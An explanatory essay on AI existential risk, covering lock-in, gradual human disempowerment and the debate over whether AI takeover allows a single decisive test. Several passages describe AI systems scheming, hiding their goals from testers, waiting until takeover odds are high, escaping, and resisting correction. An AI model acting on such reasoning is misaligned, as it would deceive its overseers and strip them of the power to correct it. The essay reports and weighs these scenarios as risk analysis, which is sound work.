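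But the same reasoning extends to ever more extreme theories. Someone who takes seriously the idea that valorium is 1,000 times better than other things should also give some credence to the idea that it is 100,000 times better, or ten billion. If each step multiplies the value by 100 and makes the theory only ten times less likely, each theory adds ten times as much to the expected value as the one before. The expected value then grows without limit, and the least plausible theories determine every decision. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method has gone wrong. They are probably right, but the problem still makes the argument from uncertainty weaker than the argument from division, which doesn't depend on comparing theories.

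### AI and worthless futures

AI may provide a more direct reason than moral theory to expect extremes. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its makers learn to aim it properly, thinks such a system would also make almost nothing of value afterwards. Evolution shaped human minds and would shape alien minds in a broadly similar way, so aliens might care about some things we would recognise. But developers train AI systems for whatever makes them capable, so Soares expects their goals to have much less in common with ours. A system might fill the reachable universe with copies of some tiny molecular shape. There might also be nobody to enjoy the result, since Soares put the probability at about 90% that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems would be conscious.

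In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven bins and gave rough probabilities for several scenarios. In one scenario, which he considered close to impossible, humans never build superintelligence. He used it to explain why he wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. The table converts his odds into percentages. The third column assumes that no aliens interfere, and the last allows for an 80% chance that aliens, or an AI they built, overpower humanity.

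| Bin | What it means | Humans left alone | Aliens may take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as glorious human civilisations throughout reachable space | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling that space with fairly happy present-day lives | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious life | 7% | 15% |
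| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious life | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% | About 0% |

Soares called these numbers off-the-cuff and unstable, but they still show that he thinks some futures fall between wonderful and worthless. He spreads his probability over six bins, and the distribution shifts a good deal when he allows for aliens. He also guesses that a future without superintelligence would be orders of magnitude worse than one that made full use of a well-aimed system. On that scale, even a Weak Utopia might have less than a hundredth of the value of a Strong one.

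In the futures Soares considers realistic, either humanity aims superintelligence at what it would ideally want, or it loses nearly everything. This division is sharp partly because of how he describes success. A company might build a system that perfectly obeys owners who want something mediocre, or a system might share some human values and miss others. Soares gives reasons to doubt that a badly aimed system would leave much of value, but those reasons apply less clearly to these partial successes.

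The undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* gives a quick list of hunches about why the future may fall between the extremes. It predicts that AI will become powerful gradually, so that weaker systems will already have changed the world and made it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Abilities may also develop unevenly, with AI surpassing all human mathematicians while remaining worse than people at other things. The essay suggests that aligning AI may be fairly easy, but that people probably wouldn't then use it to pursue the best future they could conceive. They would compromise, much as they do now, and perhaps trade with AI systems as well. This last hunch deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it would lead to a middling future even if technical alignment turns out to be easy.

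Someone could also defend a weaker version of Dichotomy. The commenter mentioned in the previous section suspected that *most* lasting changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the possible value, but allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. This weaker version is more plausible than the strict one, and it may be closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

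But it supports maxipok less than it seems to. Suppose nine out of ten possible lock-ins would each destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth would destroy 50%. Preventing the tenth is still more than half as valuable as preventing any of the others. If the tenth is twice as easy to prevent, or if everyone else is ignoring it, it could be the best thing to work on. So people need to know which lock-ins they can change, as well as how many are disastrous.

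The commenter had a fair complaint. People need guidance on how to do better before they give up a useful rule, and proof that better actions exist is not enough. MacAskill and Assadi do make suggestions, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and institutions that keep any single country or company from controlling advanced AI. They also propose working on any challenge that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But they have not shown that following this advice would achieve more than following maxipok.

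### Value as a product

Even if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover, it might still end up far from the best future. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call this claim "no easy eutopia", where a eutopia is a future with most of the value that humanity could achieve. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would be eutopias unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best ones.

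One argument that the value of the future is close to all or nothing treats that value as a product of several factors. A civilisation might need to treat digital minds well, use the resources of space well, share power fairly, avoid causing suffering and understand what makes a life good. If the value is the sum of these five factors, a society that gets four completely right and the fifth completely wrong achieves 80% of the possible value. If the value is their product, that society achieves none of it. A society that gets every factor half right achieves 50% if the factors are added and about 3% if they are multiplied.

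If each of the five factors were independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average future would have about 3% of the possible value. About 92% of futures would have less than a tenth, and fewer than one in a thousand would have more than half. These futures would differ greatly in relative terms, since one with 5% of the possible value is fifty times as good as one with 0.1%, but nearly all of them would be close to the bottom of the scale.

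So the argument conflicts with Dichotomy. Futures don't form a second cluster near the top, and surviving does not secure most of the value. But futures aren't spread evenly between nothing and everything either. By a strict enough definition, most of the surviving futures in this example would themselves be existential catastrophes.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that reasons well about one moral question may reason well about the others. If all five factors always had the same score, the average would rise to about 17%, and 13% of futures would have more than half of the possible value. Even then, about a quarter would have between a tenth and a half of it. Real societies probably fall between full independence and identical scores.

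A narrow target can still be likely to be hit. As Forethought points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed to build them. Wings also evolved in animals, although hardly any possible genomes produce them. If enough future people deliberately look for the best way to use their resources, they might find it. The odds of a near-best future therefore depend on what people will want and how well they can bargain with those who want something else. As discussed earlier, nothing guarantees convergence.

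### Would smaller changes last?

Maxipok might still be good advice even if Dichotomy is false. Wars, dictatorships and changes in moral outlook can matter for centuries, but perhaps their effects always disappear over a million years. Extinction is permanent, and if it is the only event with permanent effects, people who care about the very long term should concentrate on preventing it, however widely the value of surviving futures varies.

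MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism, and point out that it would justify protecting the survival of *some* civilisation that began with humans, which is a different rule from maxipok. AI systems that took over and killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, so a consistent sceptic would have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment. Anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long run has to predict that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill asks why someone willing to make that prediction should refuse to say whether the far future would go better with the United States or China as the dominant power.

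He also argues that extinction is a less special case than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would evolve and rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If we take both chances as one half, our region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. So if a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. Both chances are guesses about events nobody has observed, but the sceptic cannot simply assume they are zero.

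MacAskill's main reply is that lock-in could make other changes last as long as extinction. He draws on *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which examines what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if an observer would be quite uncertain about its long-run form before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The society may keep changing in other ways.

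No regime has lasted forever, but MacAskill thinks that much of what has kept history moving could stop. History could then settle into one state, like a roulette ball that moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Regimes have changed because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and the institutions they leave behind drift from their original purpose. Rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions have also disrupted them.

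AGI could remove several of these causes at once. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI control over the police and the army, by then largely machines, and stores copies in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Later versions might change as they learn, but the power can reload the original to check them, as if the US Supreme Court could summon Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

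A dictator would not need a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Later rulers might design citizens, digital or biological, who sincerely approve of the regime and so have no wish to rebel. People could also alter their own minds to make their present beliefs unshakeable.

Lock-in does not require a single ruler, either. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. If so, whoever claims a system first could keep it indefinitely, and the initial division of space would be nearly permanent. Earlier events can matter by leading to lock-in. A dictator who secures power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then obtain AGI in time to keep power permanently.

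Even if lock-in is feasible, today's choices might not determine which values are locked in. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition among many groups could gradually favour whichever values spread best. In the first case a great deal depends on who takes over, but in the second the same values might win whatever anyone does now, and lock-in would then give people no lasting influence. In reply to a similar argument, MacAskill and Assadi say that future people will probably understand such pressures and could agree to resist them, though that would require a degree of coordination that people have rarely managed.

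Even an AGI with fixed goals might change how it interprets them. One commenter noted that it would keep gathering evidence, and new evidence can change what a concept means to those who use it. An AGI told to protect "liberty" in the 18th-century sense would have to decide whether the word covers beings that nobody had imagined at the time. Checking later versions against the original might catch an outright change of goals, but the original would also have to decide whether "liberty" covers those beings.

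MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by its variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

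## Partial and gradual loss of human control

Humans might lose influence in a single day, as in a coup, or over many years, through changes that each look harmless or even welcome at the time. The most detailed accounts of gradual loss describe processes that could end in total loss, so a slow pace alone doesn't show that stopping the process at any point would save part of what was at stake.

### A whimper, then a bang

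Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early account of gradual loss of control. He notes that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. A police force can learn to reduce reported crime more easily than to prevent crime, and an adviser can make investors feel influential more easily than he can give them influence. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap.

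Companies might then report rising profits while manipulating their customers, and the police might create a sense of safety by suppressing complaints. People would fix such problems for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated for humans to design, and people would hand that job to machines as well. Many people really would be getting richer, so experts could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there might be no point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

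He also described a "bang", in which a slow decline could lead to a sudden and complete loss of control. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well in training because that helps them get it. They might do useful work for years. But once society depended on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the influence-seeking systems would have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a chain of failures that left humans with no control.

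### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the accumulative route to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor may add up to a major effect.

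Her causal model follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. It starts somewhere, perhaps with a software fault or a trading error.
2. It spreads along the connections between systems.
3. It grows, because one system's errors become another's inputs or because the effects loop back to their source.
4. If it pushes the whole network past a critical threshold, the network changes abruptly into a different state.

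On the decisive route, a single AI system starts the disturbance and can reach almost everything. Each resource it gains helps it to gain more, and nothing counteracts this growth. On the accumulative route, many AI systems each disturb one part of the economy, politics or the military. These disturbances reinforce one another, and society gets worse at correcting them.

A simplified power grid shows how slow change can produce the final stage. Suppose ten equal power stations share the demand, and a station shuts down if it has to exceed its capacity. When each runs at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other nine rise to 78% and still meet the demand. Demand then rises slowly over the years until each station runs at 92%. If one fails now, the other nine would need to run at 102%, so they shut down too. Nobody would have noticed anything as the load passed 90%, but from then on a single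 failure could black out the whole grid.

In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario for 2040, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power and communication networks, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.

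Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under conditions they were not built for. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

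The final step is the hardest to believe, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains why a crisis would spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis of AI risk, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that evidence of global disruption is not yet evidence of collapse, and that claiming a collapse would be permanent requires further evidence.

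*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without an AI system or anyone else gaining it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Humans might also lose control while everything appears to work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems have always needed human work and cooperation. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

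In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. A company that insisted that humans supervise every decision would fall behind faster rivals.

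States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. One of the paper's co-authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens can already listen to them less, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also use AI to predict protests and automated forces to stop them.

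Culture has had a similar limit. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an idea could keep spreading while doing people great harm.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one social system, such as the state, to correct another, such as the economy, could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, this replaces lost wages, but citizens who once financed the state now depend on it, which gives it more power over them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier. All of this can happen without AI systems plotting against people or even disobeying their owners.

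People could begin to lose control well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might outperform people who work alone even if the assistant distorts its user's view of reality or leads her to act against her own values. More and more important work would then reflect values that nobody on the team would have chosen.

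Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of a much larger economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to obtain food, land or basic freedom. A simple calculation shows how relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment.

Suppose humans own 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems own the rest. All wealth earns 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, but people spend most of their returns, so human wealth grows by only 3% a year. After a century, humans are 19 times as rich as at the start, but their share of wealth has fallen to about 1%. If the price of land has risen in proportion to total wealth, they can afford only about a seventieth as much land as before. Duvenaud expects something similar, with a long period in which life is "kind of OK" until machines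 and people begin to compete for a scarce resource.

### Would everyone lose power?

The calculation assumes that AI systems own wealth, which Tom Davidson questions in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says that wages may vanish but that humans will still own capital by default, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would also still choose which films, news and companions to pay for.

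Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people who own capital, run AI companies or lead governments. He doubts that competition would then push those people aside too, because they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and only a few dozen people would need to agree. He guesses that a future in which developers solve technical alignment but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

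Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, so a population that lives on investments depends on the state even more. People may also keep formal power after losing real power. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now the agency only carries the king's title. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to similarly serve the institution rather than its nominal leader.

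Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to these three. On this reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest. It shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it gives little support to the idea that they fail to notice the loss.

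Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the theory he was criticising. In this scenario, AI companies find that flattery sells better than unwelcome truths. People adopt beliefs that excuse their growing reliance on AI systems, even though these systems keep over 99% of what they produce for their own purposes. Anyone who warns against this reliance seems to be attacking everyone else. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still less likely than a takeover by power-seeking AI.

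Duvenaud is more pessimistic, putting the chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%. But he admits he can't decisively rule out humans collecting a small income from the machine economy forever, and he calls their property rights one of the fuzzier parts of the story.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group on different grounds. He says that the feedback loops they describe only ever make things worse, whereas societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, and may do so before the technology arrives. He expects such conflicts to take history in different directions, some reversing the trend and others bringing sudden upheaval.

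This criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which protest only adds to the disorder, is fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Duvenaud thinks resistance could even speed up the loss of control. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to block roads, he says, governments would feel forced to restrict protest. This is possible, but the outcome depends on how strong the competitive pressure would be compared with the opposition to it, which neither he nor his co-authors have measured.

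*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, questions the theory's assumption that present institutions serve people well enough for voters and customers to correct mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less protection to lose, and any plan that relies on those corrections is weaker than it looks.

### Slow, partial and reversible

If Davidson is right, it's hard to say whether the loss is partial or total, because humanity as a whole would keep nearly all its power while almost every person lost theirs. Chin and colleagues similarly say that control depends on who has it and at what level. A family may have no say over its electricity supplier and still decide how to raise its children.

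The amount of control people lose is also separate from how quickly they lose it and whether they can get it back. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to describe any loss of control by its severity and persistence, and speed is a third feature. The four cases below combine these features in different ways.

| Case | How control goes | How much people lose | Can they regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
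| People let AI handle their investments but can change providers | Slowly | Some | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 | Slowly, then suddenly | Nearly all | Perhaps never |
| AI systems seize most of the world in a week and leave humans one continent for good | Suddenly | Most, but not all | No |
| A faulty update locks staff out of every automated port for a day | Suddenly | All control of the ports | Yes |

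Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They stress that a low number at one moment doesn't show that the loss is permanent, since people might delegate nearly everything and still be able to take it back. By the same reasoning, a society could score fairly high today and already be unable to stop its agency from declining.

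A gradual loss of control can still end in total loss. In the power grid example, years of small changes lead to a point where the next fault causes total failure. The wealth calculation has no such point, but the human share still approaches zero. The final outcome would be a matter of degree if the loss could stop partway and not resume.

Several people who take gradual loss of control seriously doubt that it would stop partway. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where people become partly disempowered and then either fail to align a powerful AI or face a much faster takeover. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans probably would not survive long after such a loss. Neither man has shown that a partial loss must become total.

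People may also lose the ability to reverse course before they lose most of their control. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He said these employees would eventually do nearly all the world's work and would not want to give it back. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. The humans in his example might still be giving orders and living well when they lost the power to change the arrangement.

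*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues made finding such points a research priority. It also warns that people may not detect small decreases in control until they have already ceded authority. Davidson is more hopeful that a slow process would leave time to understand the problem and respond. A slow decline could offer many warnings or none, and whether early failures would give a usable warning depends on timing.

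Slow change can still have very large stakes. The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI might take many decades or even centuries to become dominant, and that lock-in could happen even then. He adds that being "in power" is a matter of degree. A democratic government is mostly in power, while even North Korea's government is not absolutely in power. An AI system could have as much power as an elected government, or power limited only by the laws of physics. The same amount of power can also be used in a democratic or totalitarian way.

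Risk estimates often don't show these differences. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he adds that he made up the number. That estimate would fit both a 10% chance of losing everything and a certain loss of a tenth of the future's value.

### What it would take to keep a share

Some losses could be partial and permanent. Humans might keep the Earth while AI systems used the rest of the solar system, or receive a fixed fraction of the machine economy's output. They might instead keep a veto over a few matters, such as the use of force on Earth or changes to the constitution.

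A fixed share of all capital is harder to maintain than a fixed income. Davidson suggests the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. If humans own all the capital, this might work indefinitely. If AI systems own some and reinvest what they earn, people who spend all their interest will own a smaller share each year, even though they never spend their savings. To keep their share steady, they would have to reinvest as large a share of their returns as the AI systems do, or receive regular transfers that grow with the economy.

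Someone must also keep enforcing the arrangement, even when people can offer nothing in return. A promise from one powerful AI system might be enough if that system had no rivals and its values could not drift. If many systems competed, those that gave land and energy to humans might fall behind those that didn't. The competitors would then need a treaty that bound them all and a way to check that everyone kept it.

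A human council could have the legal power to veto military action and still be unable to use it. British monarchs can still refuse assent to a law, but none has done so since 1708. Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subordinates whose goals fit well enough with their own. The council has to learn about an operation before it starts and understand what it reads. The machines must obey a refusal. The country must also be able to survive a refusal, or the council will approve whatever its advisers call necessary.

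Davidson gives a reason to think in-between outcomes would not last. Gradual disempowerment seems most distinctive when AI systems are neither hostile nor fully reliable, but people would set millions of these systems to work on alignment. If the systems were fairly well aligned, they would help make their successors better aligned, and the improvement would continue. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would become an ordinary takeover. He allows that in-between outcomes might still last, since systems could be harmless but no help with alignment, or companies might choose not to sell truthful AI even when they knew how to build it.

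His argument is about the quality of AI systems, but a partial outcome can also come from a bargain. Two well-aligned systems serving different owners might agree to divide resources, just as well-governed countries still have borders. The share each side kept would depend on how much power it had when they made the deal and on whether either could later break it. Stable partial outcomes are therefore possible, but a gradual process will produce one only if people secure their share while they still have something to bargain with.

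### Prosperity without influence

Some people doubt that losing control would be a catastrophe if life remained good. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Matthew Barnett (2025) objects to treating the prevention of human disempowerment as the main goal. In a reply to the post in which Kulveit (2025) announced *Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, yet few people regret it, because individual aristocrats did not have to become worse off and many others gained. Barnett thinks humans could likewise live well beside AI systems with their own goals, and that those systems might matter morally too.

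Barnett compares humans in such a world to retired people, who no longer work but live comfortably on savings, investments and pensions. He says the law already protects each of us, even though we are helpless against the combined strength of everyone else.

The comparison leaves out why the law protects retired people. The voters, judges and police officers who uphold their rights are human, have ageing parents, and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would not have those reasons to protect humans. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land while the rest of society comes to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of digital minds. The family have done nothing wrong, and their property was legal when they settled there.

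People without influence would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever had it. A tenant whose landlord charges her no rent because he likes her may live well, but she could lose her home if he dies or changes his mind. Even if goodwill had only a 1% chance of failing each century, it would probably fail within 10,000 years. Influence doesn't guarantee welfare, since people who control their own affairs still start wars and wreck their surroundings, but it lets them respond when their circumstances change.

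Under the expected-value definition, comfortable powerlessness would not be an existential catastrophe if humans were secure and the AI civilisation around them was full of worthwhile lives. But if the machines used the stars for something worthless, nearly all the value of the future could be lost, however pleasant life on Earth remained. Kulveit and colleagues likewise consider the loss enormous even if nobody's quality of life falls.

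In response to arguments like Barnett's, Duvenaud says humans should stay in charge and decide for themselves. If the best future turns out to belong mostly to AI, people still in control can choose to create it. Davidson objects to such caution because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and he argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Both views allow people to delegate a great deal while they can still reverse it. They conflict over permanent delegation, because people would have to judge the AI systems' values correctly before seeing what those systems did with unlimited power.

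## One decisive test or many deployments?

Humanity may have to judge the values of AI systems in advance even if nobody chooses to give them power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that AI systems will one day be able to take power without permission, and that no safe experiment can show beforehand what they would do. Their critics expect a long series of releases, each a little more capable than the last, with many chances to notice and correct mistakes.

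### Before and After

In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. They divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to win a conflict with humanity. Before that point, a system is too weak to kill everyone and cannot stop its developers from changing its goals. After it, any system that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so it must never try. The argument has four premises:

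1. At some point, an AI system or a group of them will be able to take over if it tries.
2. Developers must align AI before that point, and the alignment must still hold afterwards.
3. Nobody can safely test whether it will hold, because a true test needs a system that really could take over.
4. If the alignment does not hold, the failure is final.

The first premise could hold even if AI improves gradually. Chess programs reached the level of the best human players and kept improving, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to do the same in every field, however long that takes. The premise does not require a single dominant system either, and Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine thousands of systems around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would benefit them.

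The reason for the second premise is that developers can correct a weak system that turns out to have the wrong goals, but a system strong enough to take over could refuse to be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design their goals line by line, so there is no list of goals to inspect.

They explain the third premise with an analogy. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country. You first make him mock dictator of your town, to see whether he abuses the position. The townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or refuse him the real job. Good behaviour in the town is therefore weak evidence of what Bob would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament. A weak AI system is in a similar position, because it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

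Developers might try to get around this by reading the system's internal workings, or by simulating a chance to take over so convincingly that the system believes it is real. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the system's mind works, which nobody can check in the one situation that matters. The mind might also change greatly as it became more intelligent, or build successors unlike anything researchers had studied.

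The fourth premise sets AI apart from most engineering. When a rocket explodes on the launch pad, engineers investigate and build a better one, but nobody would be able to do the same after a successful AI takeover.

These premises don't guarantee disaster. Engineers who understand their machine well enough sometimes succeed at the first attempt, even in conditions they could not reproduce on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they think nobody understands AI nearly that well. Someone who thinks the science is further along could accept all four premises and still expect things to go well.

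### A long series of models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on AI safety at OpenAI, replied to the book in autumn 2025, saying its division into Before and After was too sharp. He pictures a sequence of models, *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃ and so on, that gradually gain ability, with no clear point at which one becomes superintelligent. Companies give these models tasks that take minutes, then hours, then months, and put them to work in more and more places.

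Barak's version of the analogy has many generations of Bobs. An early one does an intern's work, and a later one manages a team of other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town, and another might run a province, long before any of them could rule a country. The first sign of trouble would come at the very end only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly, and these systems don't yet do anything else perfectly.

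Barak argues that developers face a series of problems, *A*₁ to *Aₙ*, rather than a single "Game Day". They have to extend what they have learned to the next problem, *Aₙ*₊₁, which is a much smaller step than going from a chatbot that gives out a drug recipe to a system that conquers the world. If alignment methods are failing, he expects AI to cause real and growing harm well before it can kill everyone.

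He also thinks the word "takeover" is vague. It is unclear whether control of a company would count, or of North Korea, or of the United States. The abilities a takeover might need, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, will probably arrive at different times. Several companies will run many copies of many models, and if all the copies consider escaping, some may get caught even if every one judges its chances correctly. A disaster without warning would require model *Mₙ* to care only about taking over, to identify with future models, and to wait for one of them to act.

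Barak agrees that if society came to rely on AI systems everywhere and they all turned malicious at once, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly including human extinction. He thinks current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need new ones. He expects humanity to have many chances, though it could waste them all.

Barak sees one way the series could take very little time. Suppose each model can train a more intelligent successor with half the computing power and in half the time. If one generation takes eight months, the next takes four and the one after that takes two. An unlimited number of generations would fit into 16 months, and developers would have less time to study each new one. Barak points out that even this wouldn't happen in a split second, but it would leave little time to learn from mistakes.

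### Smooth progress, sudden behaviour

Yudkowsky answered that people can learn from failures before the threshold, but a failure after it kills the people who would have learned. Even if AI crosses the threshold smoothly, methods developed before it still have to work after it.

A calculation from the same online discussion shows how smooth progress could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. In this hypothetical example, an AI system wants to take over, and its chance of success rises by one percentage point a day. It will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. For 22 days it behaves just like a harmless system, and on day 23 it tries to take over.

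A careful company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The system would then try on day 18, when its real chance was only 18%, and the company would probably catch it. That would be a valuable warning, but the company would have run an 18% risk of disaster to get it, and would still need a way to stop the system from trying when its chances were better.

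Barak objected that the example assumes a single system that cares only about taking over. With many copies, he thinks some might be caught. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a case in which many copies would help less. It concerns *schemers*, AI systems that hide their real goals from the people who train and test them. Suppose every schemer above ability level X can hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then catch only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also differ in important ways from those that can avoid detection. And if schemers do not mind which of them takes over, it makes sense for the weaker ones to wait.

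Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic, and he broadly agreed with Barak that researchers will probably be able to study schemers in advance. But he thought the work could easily go badly, because schemers would try to avoid being studied and researchers might be very rushed. As one remedy, he suggested creating schemers that don't share goals with one another, since these would have more reason to take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study.

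Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, also expects progress to be fairly continuous, but fast. He would be more hopeful if he expected several failed attempts before a successful one, with AI systems seizing a data centre or winning over a company's leaders and then getting caught. He does not expect even one such failure. He also points out that tests detect some kinds of misalignment and miss others, so each new model might look better than the last while the undetected kinds got worse.

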